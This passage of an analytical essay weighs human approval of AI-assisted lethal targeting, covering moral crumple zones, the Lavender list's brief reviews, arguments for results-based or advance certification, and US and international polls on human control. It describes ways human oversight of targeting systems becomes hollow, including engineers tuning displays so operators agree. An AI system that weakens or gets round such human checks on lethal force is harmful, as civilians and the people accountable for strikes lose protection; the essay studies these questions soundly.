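A person who approves strikes without real control may also take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents with automated systems, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

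One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

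The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had enough information to react, but Elish argues that the system left them poorly placed to act on it. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people aboard died, and American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

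An officer who approves a strike on a wrongly labelled truck could take the blame in the same way. An inquiry would find the officer's name on the approval, but responsibility for the training data, the staffing and the time limit would be spread among many people. Elish noticed the same mismatch between responsibility and control in aviation, where American regulations still make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft although computers do most of the flying.

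Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and all of them are civilian, so they can't show how often the pattern occurs in armies. She also found an exception in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The accidents came to light slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A strike that kills a family on camera would fit that description, but one that stays secret would not. Experiments can test whether people do blame the nearest human.

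Not everyone who approves a strike is a crumple zone, either. An analyst whose superiors allow 20 seconds for each target may be one, but the commander who set that limit is not, because he had the power to allow more time.

### Leaders behind the machine

Filler worries more about those commanders, and warns that leaders may treat machine outputs as "moral insulation". Software divides a decision to kill into small technical steps: collecting data, classifying it, scoring the system's confidence and recommending a target. Each person can then feel like a technician. The commander at the end of the process sees a high confidence score and can tell himself that the system certified the risk. If the strike goes wrong, senior leaders can claim that they lacked knowledge or control, leaving the operators to answer for it. Abraham similarly told Democracy Now! that "AI-based warfare allows people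 to escape accountability."

Filler considers this escape psychological and political, since the commander remains just as responsible as before. He sees no difference between a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it and one who orders fire on an unverified report. He also worries about decisions to start a war. A leader whose software predicts an imminent attack with high confidence may feel that the technology forced him to strike first, when he chose to.

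Filler offers no direct evidence that commanders who use AI feel this way, and some research he cites on drone crews suggests the opposite. Crews who watch people in high definition for long periods often feel close to those they kill, and some suffer for it afterwards. So insulation may depend on what the approver sees. Somebody who has watched the farmhouse for a day will find it harder to believe that a machine made the decision than somebody who has seen only a name and a score. The context that Villar wants for legal reasons might also keep commanders aware of what they are doing.

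### Improving the review or dropping it

Defenders of human approval can accept nearly all of this criticism. Asaro already held that a human decision is necessary but not sufficient, so rubber-stamping does not meet his requirement. Meyer observes that people decide the level of oversight. If reviewers lack time and information, an army can give them more of both, whereas removing the reviewers would end any chance of catching a mistake at that stage.

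That decision would take time to carry out, though perhaps not an impossible amount. An hour's review for each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list would have taken 100 analysts, working 12 hours a day, about a month. An army willing to strike more slowly could do that. But an army that adopts targeting software to strike faster has little reason to slow down, and the public is unlikely to demand it if they believe a human already checks each target. This is the critics' best answer, but it counts more against advertising a hollow approval than against keeping one and trying to improve it.

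The objection is also a problem for rules that forbid fully autonomous weapons but allow any system with a human approver. If the approver can't judge the target, such a system may be as dangerous to the people in the farmhouse as a fully autonomous one. Villar wants states to ask whether a human made the relevant judgment, not merely whether a human was present. She doesn't conclude that they should ban AI from warfare.

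She would accept software that only presents the information an army has gathered and leaves people to decide who or what is a lawful target. The IDF's description of Lavender as a database comes close to this, but Abraham's description of it as a scored list does not, so her test depends as much on how officers use a tool as on what the tool is. The test is also hard to apply, because software that selects ten minutes of film from a thousand hours already determines what the analyst will see.

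Elliott would allow software to nominate targets if analysts investigated each nomination before it reached the staff who plan strikes. He wants to keep the two groups apart so that the people who carry out attacks don't also decide whom to attack. Cox thinks separating them would make matters worse because intelligence and operations staff make fewer mistakes when they work closely together.

Elish suggests that certification should cover the human and the machine together. Regulators certify an autopilot if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although researchers have found that people cope badly with sudden handovers. For targeting, certifying reviewers and the system together would mean testing whether the reviewers catch bad nominations with the time and information they would have in a war.

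Filler places the greatest demands on the commander, who must be able to explain when and why the system is reliable before delegating lethal action to it. He also wants a record that links every lethal outcome to a named person's authorisation. He would accept judgment exercised earlier, through testing, legal review and strict limits on what the system may attack, in place of a human check at the last moment, which he thinks may be impractical against very fast weapons. Villar distrusts such advance decisions because nobody can foresee everything that will happen around the farmhouse.

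## The view that accuracy and earlier decisions matter more than final approval

Villar and Elliott want the people who approve strikes to have more time and better information. Other writers doubt that a last-minute human check deserves so much attention. Some judge a weapon by its results. They argue that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on human approval means more civilians die. Others think human judgment is essential but does more good earlier, when people design and test a weapon, write the rules for using it and decide to launch it.

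### Judging a weapon by its results

Heller (2025) argues in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the weapon can comply with the law of war there at least as well as human soldiers would, and that the state that wants to use it must prove this. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but may take decades to meet it in close fighting in crowded cities, or may never do so. He was more hopeful in 2023, when he predicted that accurate aim would eventually give machines the advantage even in close urban combat, at least in limiting harm to bystanders.

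If a weapon does pass, Heller thinks the law would oblige armies to use it, because they must take "constant care" to spare civilians. Even Sparrow has conceded that there would be a strong case for a machine that killed fewer civilians, whatever its other faults. Heller admits that he can't refute people who would oppose even a machine that obeyed the law perfectly, and can only reject their premise that dignity outweighs the lives it might save.

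Most of Heller's evidence is about soldiers. He imagines one who comes across children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. A calm soldier might read her face, realise that it is a game and lower his rifle, and Heller accepts that a machine might not. He then changes the scenario so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, the boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger and shoot. Heller thinks opponents of autonomous weapons have the calm soldier in mind, although combat produces many more like the recruit.

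Experiments give Heller some support. Kevin Fleming and colleagues gave American military cadets brief glimpses of men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a drill, and had them quickly decide whether to shoot. The cadets wrongly shot at men with tools more often if they had just seen a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. Distance from the fighting doesn't remove such errors. In a test that Bruce Perrin and two colleagues reported in 1993, naval air-defence officers used radar signals, flight schedules and radio messages to judge how threatening approaching aircraft were. The officers gave more weight to evidence that fitted their conclusions and took little account of how reliable each source was. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. This is probably the most relevant of the studies Heller cites, because the officers' job resembles that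 of an officer who approves strikes.

Heller also cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. Another estimate, for Afghanistan alone, is 50 per cent. Compassion could not have prevented these deaths, because the attackers thought they were killing fighters.

All this is a good reason to distrust tired and frightened people, but it doesn't show how well machines would do in their place. Heller offers less evidence about machines. He mentions a Chinese company's program that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with about 95 per cent accuracy, roughly as well as people do. But a jacket in a product photograph is much easier to recognise than a uniform seen through smoke. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, claimed only that machines would eventually do better in "at least some combat situations",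 which is easier to defend.

### Whether anyone can make the comparison

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody has the figures for Heller's test. Armies are secretive, and there are no good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong. A machine's accuracy rate comes from a sample of test data and may not hold in a new place or against an enemy who behaves differently. States have not agreed on how many errors would be too many. A single accuracy rate can also mislead, because a system has to recognise both its targets and everything that isn't a target, and one that finds nearly every tank could still attack tractors. Bo warns that developers don't always train systems for both tasks.

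Heller answers that the same doubts apply to soldiers. He argues that no army can prepare recruits for every situation or make them truly fear death in an exercise, whereas a machine can rehearse far more battles and doesn't feel fear that could distort its choices. He adds that psychologists have still learned a good deal about how people decide under pressure, and that there are extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. These points are fair, but they help him less than he suggests. If tests of soldiers and of machines are both unreliable, nobody knows which is better, and under Heller's own rule the state has to show that the machine is at least as good. So if Bo is right about the missing figures, Heller's test would forbid many of the weapons he hopes for, at least until somebody collects those figures.

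Bo also objects that armies mostly plan to combine soldiers and machines rather than choose between them, which makes it hard to say whose mistake a wrong strike was. Suppose software marks a man as a likely fighter partly because he keeps changing his phone number, and an officer approves the strike. Someone decided that changing numbers was suspicious, the software found the match, and the officer accepted it.

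Heller agrees that people and machines will often work together, and that Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel is concerning. But he concludes that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can. This rule is too simple, because a machine may make fewer mistakes than a soldier working alone but more than the two would make together, provided the soldier notices some of the machine's errors and doesn't overrule too many of its correct decisions. To justify removing the person, an army would have to show that the machine does better alone than with a soldier checking it, not just that it does better than a soldier alone.

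### Moving the decision earlier

Heller wants to replace meaningful human control with what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting starts, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets, then establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. At that stage they have time to consider alternatives and argue with colleagues. A person approving attacks during a battle has to rely on quick intuition, the source of most of the biases in Heller's studies.

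Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a similar case in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He considers last-minute overrides the least trustworthy way to correct a targeting system in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. They might judge it by its movement, the time of day or its distance from known fighters. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into software. If they aren't, he sees the soldier's decision as a guess made under stress and therefore a poor safeguard.

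He also points out that any rule for attacking vans has to balance two kinds of error. Suppose a hundred white vans pass and five carry fighters. On a cautious setting, the software might flag three of those five and two harmless vans. On an aggressive setting, it might flag all five and twenty harmless ones. Better software would improve both results, but somebody would still have to choose how many harmless vans to endanger to stop one more van carrying fighters. Santoro thinks senior people should settle this in advance, under military doctrine and with political accountability, so that the answer doesn't depend on the nerves of whoever is on duty.

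This argument is persuasive about the choice of setting, since a society should not want each operator to invent their own, but it is less persuasive about individual strikes. Santoro has in mind an operator with almost no time and no information beyond what the software has. An officer with an hour to consider the truck beside the farmhouse can learn things that aren't in the software's data, such as whether a friendly unit has spoken to the farmer.

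Santoro would still have people watch during combat for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of its attacks, instead of second-guessing individual decisions. But according to Heller's sources, people are as bad at monitoring machines for long periods as they are at sudden handovers. A pattern also takes several attacks to become visible, so monitors might notice the fault only after it had killed people.

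### Approval that engineers have tuned

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022), a philosopher who has worked on military ethics at the US Naval Academy, raises a different problem that would remain even if operators had plenty of time. Her main example is CODE, an American project to let one person supervise a group of drones. The operator seems to have a great deal of control, drawing a box on a map for the drones to search, confirming each target they find, and then accepting or rejecting their plan of attack.

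Engineers, however, test such a system together with its operators. If the system and operators together make too many mistakes, the engineers may change what the operators see. Davidovic imagines software that correctly identifies a target beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. Test operators keep refusing to attack, so the engineers remove the misleading object from the display. The results improve because the operators start to agree with the software, but they agree partly because the engineers designed the display to make them agree.

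Her example is invented, and she gives no evidence of how often this happens. But it illustrates a danger in judging approval by test results alone, because the next object that looks like a school bus may be one, and the operator will no longer see it.

Davidovic also questions whether approving each target has any moral value of its own. An operator might attack a man because he is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Or the operator might instruct a base-defence system to attack anyone in a marked area who meets those conditions. If the information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between the two. She would require a human to confirm each target only where that gives better results. But she suggests that armies should perhaps not use AI at all for some purposes, such as robots that hunt people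 by facial recognition.

### Control through limits on place, time and target

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a commander can also control a weapon that nobody can call back. He compares this to setting your office thermostat to 72°F and leaving. You still control the temperature, because the thermostat is carrying out your decision. In Wood's view, control requires people to set the rules that a weapon follows, which he calls the "policy loop", a term he takes from another writer, but they need not take part in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies those rules.

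His main military example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A responsible commander who knows this would keep it away from farmland, or send it at night when farmers are indoors but enemy tanks are still in the field. The commander could also require matching readings from several sensors before the weapon attacks, or program it never to strike objects with certain markings. Each of these limits is set before launch and prevents some mistakes.

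Wood calls a weapon of this kind "will-extending" because it carries out its user's decision. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand their decisions to a machine. His main example is AI decision support, which governments usually present as safer because a human approves the result. On this view, an officer who merely accepts a recommended target has decided less than a commander who studied an area and then launched a weapon nobody could stop. Wood allows that good design and training can keep decision support from having this effect.

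Wood's argument has important limits, most of which he states himself. The commander has to understand the weapon and act in good faith. The weapon must not keep learning in the field, because its behaviour could then change in ways nobody had approved. Wood argues only that lack of control is not a sufficient reason to forbid all such weapons, not that armies ought to have them.

Wood also uses "control" in an undemanding sense. If the anti-tank weapon destroys a farmer's bulldozer, he says the commander still controlled it, just as someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle while using it criminally. This helps decide whom to blame. But campaigners wanted meaningful control to prevent such strikes, and a standard that the reckless gunman meets can't do that alone. Wood relies on the other laws of war to forbid reckless uses.

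Still, some of the people who developed the idea of meaningful human control have looked beyond the single attack. In a paper for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff, one of the idea's early theorists, describes meaningful human control as the structures that people create to manage how they fight. In her view, a weapon that can't comply with those structures is forbidden. So the disagreement with Wood is partly about how strict the advance rules should be.

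### When there is no time to approve

Some weapons have to work faster than a person can, such as a ship's last defence against an incoming missile, which has only seconds to fire. The Aegis system on American warships can track and engage more than a hundred targets at once. The commander chooses its settings beforehand, which the navy calls "doctrines", and can require approval for one kind of threat while letting the system respond to another by itself. Davidovic regards this as human judgment, even though a person doesn't approve every shot.

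In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (2024), the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish add other cases in which live supervision may be impossible. An enemy may jam the radio link, there may be more machines than people can watch, or the data may be too complex to follow. People may then be able to exercise control only in advance. Boardman and McNeish say this puts a much greater burden on the earlier decisions, because designers and commanders have to foresee the moral and legal problems that an operator would otherwise deal with as they arose.

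Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee a better decision when time is short either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had shown that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Heller cites this as a case of people trusting a machine too little, though it doesn't show that Aegis would not have fired on its own.

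Heller expects faster weapons and large swarms of drones to make human control impossible in much of warfare. Bode and her colleague Tom Watts concluded from their research on air defence that international law should forbid weapons too fast or complex for people to control. Heller replies that such a ban makes sense only if uncontrolled weapons cause more needless deaths. But a weapon's speed can't prove that they don't. It means only that a person can't supervise the weapon, which might be a reason either to trust the machine or not to build it.

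The argument from speed is most convincing for missile defence, where the target is a missile and waiting may kill a whole crew. It is much weaker for the truck beside the farmhouse if the truck will be there all afternoon. If Abraham's source really spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, it was not because a missile was incoming. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagement, so that commanders could not shorten it at will. Such a rule would need an exception for missile defence, and armies would resist it wherever they expected a faster enemy, which could eventually be almost everywhere.

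### Who checks the earlier decisions

Lavender is an awkward case for people who want human judgment to come earlier. If Abraham's sources are right, the accuracy check that preceded its extensive use was a kind of certification. Heller could answer that nobody showed Lavender to be better than human analysts, and Wood could answer that its users relied on it instead of using their own judgment. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on information that the army controlled. The public heard about the check only because officers talked to a journalist.

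Outsiders also can't easily check the results afterwards. The army that carried out a strike often decides which of the dead were civilians, and nobody can repeat the attack with soldiers to see whether they would have done better. Heller warns governments not to rely on weapons companies for their legal reviews, since the companies want to sell. But a government that wants a weapon also has an interest in approving it. Wood assumes good faith because, he says, no rule will restrain people who intend to ignore the rules. An army that means well in peacetime but chooses a more aggressive setting in the third week of a war is a harder case.

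Earlier decisions also involve more people, most of whom the public will never hear of. An inquiry can more easily find out who approved a particular strike than who chose the training data four years before, or who decided it was acceptable for two in every five flagged vans to be harmless. Santoro proposes holding engineers, purchasing officials and commanders responsible in proportion to their fault, as military law already does when it distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence. That could work if investigators had access to the records, and a parliament could even debate the accepted error rate in advance if it were written down. Boardman and McNeish list sharing information with civil society as a possible safeguard, though governments would have to be willing to do it.

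### What a general permission leaves out

Even a careful and public decision made in advance applies to a class of targets. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, ask whether programming a system beforehand is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Davidovic's comparison between one target and a box full of them assumes equally good information about both. That may be true at launch, but a loitering munition can stay in the air for hours, and in that time a family may arrive at a farmhouse in the box. Wood would respond by limiting the area and the flight time, which reduces the problem but also makes these weapons much less useful.

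Shany (2025) argues in *Programmed to Obey* that strict obedience to the rules of war may conflict with the humanitarian spirit behind them. This objection is meant to apply whether or not machines outperform soldiers. The rules permit soldiers to kill an enemy soldier at almost any time unless he has surrendered, has been captured or is too badly hurt to fight, but they don't require it.

Heller discusses such a case from Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They argued about what to do and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant was angry because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller has some sympathy with the sergeant, since a soldier spared today may kill somebody tomorrow. A machine authorized to attack enemy soldiers in that area would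 have shot the man unless somebody had planned for such a situation beforehand.

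## Do people want a human to make the final decision?

An official who promises that a human will make the final decision assumes that the public wants this. Pollsters have tested that assumption since at least 2013, mostly in the United States. When they simply ask whether a person should decide, large majorities say yes. But many of the same people are comfortable with autonomous weapons, so it is less clear why they want a human to decide, or how much they would give up to have one.

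### Surveys before 2026

In Carpenter's 2013 YouGov survey of Americans, 55 per cent opposed leaving lethal targeting decisions to machines, most of them strongly, while 26 per cent favoured it at least somewhat and 18 per cent weren't sure. She argued on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that many of the unsure leaned towards caution. One of them had no firm opinion but thought such weapons "dangerous enough with a human controller, let alone a robot", so a promise of human approval would hardly have reassured that respondent.

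The market research company Ipsos then ran two international surveys, in 23 countries in January 2017 and in 26 in December 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the later one, which had 500 to 1,000 respondents in each country. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike present-day drones, could choose and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed, 22 per cent were not, and 17 per cent were unsure. Mentioning the United Nations review may have made some people warier.

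Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, concluded that opinion was hardening because opposition had been only 56 per cent in 2017. That is doubtful, because Ipsos had slightly changed the question and added three countries. In less than two years, opposition also rose by 24 percentage points in China and fell by 10 in Russia, which suggests that views there were not settled. Opposition in the United States changed less, rising from about 45 per cent to 52 per cent, close to Carpenter's figure.

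Two-thirds of the opponents in 2018 said these weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable. Opponents made up 61 per cent of those surveyed, so about 40 per cent of everybody surveyed raised the moral objection. That objection, which was at the centre of the campaign, had a lot of support, but probably not from a majority.

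Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit group, in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Opinion changed when respondents had to suppose that another country was developing them, which suggests that some opposition to military AI depends on what rivals do. The poll is weaker evidence about whether people want a human to make the final decision, because a weapon can use AI and still require human approval.

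### What Americans said in 2026

On 25 February 2026, Morning Consult put much more direct questions to 1,976 American adults in an online survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79 per cent said a human "should always make the final decision" before anyone uses lethal force. The figure was 81 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans.

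Morning Consult also polled 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for rules on AI (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Three-quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. Nearly as many supported a rule that a human operator must approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill (53 per cent strongly and 20 per cent somewhat).

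The highest figure came from a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted mostly by telephone on 20–23 March. Ninety-three per cent said the military should require a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, and 7 per cent said AI alone should have the final say.

These results differ less than they seem to, because about 15 per cent of ARI's respondents said they weren't sure whether to require an operator's approval, while the two answers in the Fox News poll add up to 100 per cent. Without the unsure respondents, support for the rule in ARI's poll would be about 85 per cent. The majority also doesn't seem to depend on who paid for the poll. ARI had an interest in the result, since its president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but Fox News was not campaigning for such a rule and found even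 more support for a human decision.

Other answers in the same polls are harder to reconcile with this near-consensus. In ARI's poll, only 13 per cent opposed the rule requiring approval, yet 29 per cent agreed that AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), ARI's announcement of the results, didn't mention the 29 per cent. Bad drafting may explain part of the gap. The question began "Do you believe", which invites a yes or a no, but the answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The word "ever" also meant that people who supported the rule in general could still agree if they accepted rare exceptions.

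The Fox News results are harder to explain away. About four in ten voters were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, but only 7 per cent wanted AI alone to have the final say. So at least about three in ten voters were comfortable with autonomous weapons but wanted a human to make the final decision.

Some of them may not have known that nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual attacks. Others may have reasoned, as Wood does, that a commander who launches such a weapon within strict limits has already made the final decision. No pollster asked which they meant. The difference matters to a government that wants to keep its promise, because the second group would be satisfied with much less than approval of each strike.

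In the Fox News poll, 54 per cent of veterans were uncomfortable with autonomous weapons, compared with nearly two-thirds of all voters, though 90 per cent of veterans still wanted a human to decide. In 2013, by contrast, Carpenter found the strongest opposition among active-duty troops. Her military group included people still serving and military families, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that soldiers will always be the strongest opponents of autonomous weapons.

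People were also more cautious about using these weapons than about researching them. In ITIF's poll, 49 per cent wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, 21 per cent wanted it to develop and deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even the research. Research without deployment may be hard to sustain, since the usual reason for the research is to defend against enemies who might use such weapons, and 71 per cent accepted that reason.

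### Whom people trust

Whether a promise of human control reassures people depends on how much they trust the human. When Morning Consult asked ITIF's respondents whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 per cent chose the military and 14 per cent chose AI companies. A quarter weren't sure. The 86 per cent who didn't choose the military don't necessarily distrust it, since somebody who prefers an independent board may still trust an officer more than a machine. But the result suggests that few people would choose an officer inside the chain of command first, and that is the person most assurances of human control refer to.

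Trust in AI was no higher. In July 2026, YouGov found that 73 per cent of Americans didn't trust AI to make ethical decisions and only 11 per cent did. Later polls covered AI in general rather than weapons. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 52 per cent of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents doing so by themselves. In October, Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* described a poll in which the vast majority wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

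Neither result is strong evidence of what people think about targeting. But people who mainly fear what humans will do with AI have a reason to ask which human is in control, and they can't learn that from an assurance that some officer approved the strike.

### Who should set the limits

Supporters of the different political parties no longer agreed when pollsters asked who should be able to enforce human control. The question was prompted by a dispute in which the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its AI be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

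*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports a poll taken just before the penalty, while the government was still making threats. Two-thirds of respondents said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. When they had to choose, 53 per cent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access.

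Later polls of the public as a whole found similar views. On 6–9 March, YouGov (2026) found that 44 per cent of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, while 25 per cent thought the military should be able to use them however it wants. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March. Given a short description of the dispute, 47 per cent sided with Anthropic and 31 per cent with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 53 per cent of voters said the government should not be able to force companies to give the military unrestricted access.

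People were less keen to take sides when they could choose negotiation instead. ARI's poll asked what the government should do if a company refused these uses. Forty-one per cent wanted it to negotiate limits or safeguards, 12 per cent wanted it to force the company to comply, 16 per cent wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the United States, and 31 per cent didn't know. The poll didn't offer the option of simply accepting the refusal, so the results don't show how many people would have chosen that.

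Republican opinion varied the most with the wording. In ITIF's poll, 65 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits, but only 43 per cent said companies should be allowed to restrict use when the alternative was full military access. In YouGov's poll, taken after the dispute became public, the figure was 24 per cent. When Change Research named Hegseth, 14 per cent of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62 per cent with him. At least 58 per cent of Democrats took the company's side on each of these questions. The samples and dates differ, so the wording can't explain the whole decline. A Republican might want a human to make every lethal decision but not want a private company to insist on it.

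These results are weak evidence of what people think about human approval itself, because most of the questions combined autonomous weapons with domestic surveillance, and somebody who cared only about surveillance could side with Anthropic. Awareness of the dispute was also low in ITIF's poll, where 12 per cent had heard a lot about it and 56 per cent had heard not much or nothing. Among those aware of it, 50 per cent said penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35 per cent said it was necessary for national security.

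### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

Nearly all of these polls cover a single country, and they focus on the most alarming kind of weapon. Jungherr and colleagues asked about a wider range of uses in nine countries. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026, asking them to rate six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives the average ratings in Britain, where overall support was lowest, in China, where it was highest, and in the United States.

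| Use of AI | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
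| Finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

Fully autonomous lethal force was rated least appropriate in all nine countries, but the difference was modest. On a scale from 1 to 7, it scored below suggested attacks by between 0.22 points in Taiwan and 0.65 in Germany. Most countries still rated the autonomous system as more appropriate than not. Jungherr and colleagues write that every average was above the midpoint of the scale, which they give as 3.5. The midpoint is 4, so the British rating of 3.89 is below it, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The error matters little because every other average is above 4.

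They also measured what they call principled opposition by asking how far people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Average agreement with the first statement was very high, ranging from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet Spanish respondents, for example, averaged 6.09 on that statement and still gave the autonomous system 4.87. Like the American voters in the Fox News poll, many people seem to have accepted both the principle of human control and a weapon that violates it.

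The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each attitude was related to support for military AI among people who were alike in the other attitudes in the model. Each standardised coefficient shows how much the rating changes when an attitude is stronger by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. For the average rating of all six uses, the coefficient for principled opposition to lethal autonomy was -0.02, so people who were more strongly opposed rated military AI as a whole almost exactly as others did.

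The coefficient for the autonomous lethal use alone was -0.17. The relationship is real, since plausible values run from -0.21 to -0.13, but it amounts to about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. A belief that AI benefits society had a coefficient of 0.74, more than four times as large. This second analysis wasn't in the study's preregistered plan, so it deserves slightly less weight than the first.

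The overall result was near zero partly because principled opponents rated the three non-lethal uses slightly higher than other people did and the three lethal ones lower, so the effects partly cancelled out. These opponents don't seem to dislike military technology in general. The findings offer little support for the idea that horror at killer robots would turn the public against targeting software.

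More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more, by 0.13 points on average. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may think their country needs a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it, which would fit the Gallup poll. They also suggest that these people may just see AI as important. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations because it measured each person's attitudes only once.

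### What the six questions leave out

The nine-country study is the best international evidence available, but it tests human approval less directly than its labels suggest. The researchers call the use in the fifth row of the table "human-in-the-loop", but respondents read only that AI suggests attack options during combat. They were not told that an officer would accept or reject the suggestions, so they could have imagined an attentive commander, someone who simply pressed a button, or no human at all. The survey mentions human involvement only in the last item, where respondents are told there is none.

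Besides leaving out the human, that item is also the only one in which AI destroys anything. In the previous item, AI only makes suggestions. People may have reacted to the destruction, to the missing human or to both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to describe the same attack in two versions and mention an officer's approval in only one.

The last item may also make autonomy sound more acceptable than it would in other cases, because it describes a defence system attacking enemy units on a battlefield and mentions no civilians. Jungherr and colleagues say that principled opposition would probably predict opinion more strongly if the weapon were used offensively. A question about a loitering munition searching farmland for a truck might well have received lower ratings.

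Small differences in wording can matter even when the questions are about the same software. The Americans in the nine-country study rated AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes 4.85 on average, on the favourable side of the scale. A few weeks later, interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether they supported the military using AI "to select military targets". Fifty-one per cent were opposed and 36 per cent in favour. Respondents may have taken "select" to mean making the final choice and "identify" to mean an analyst's preparatory work. Neither question mentioned a human reviewer, so an army could cite the first result as approval of its decision-support system and a critic could cite the second as rejection of it.

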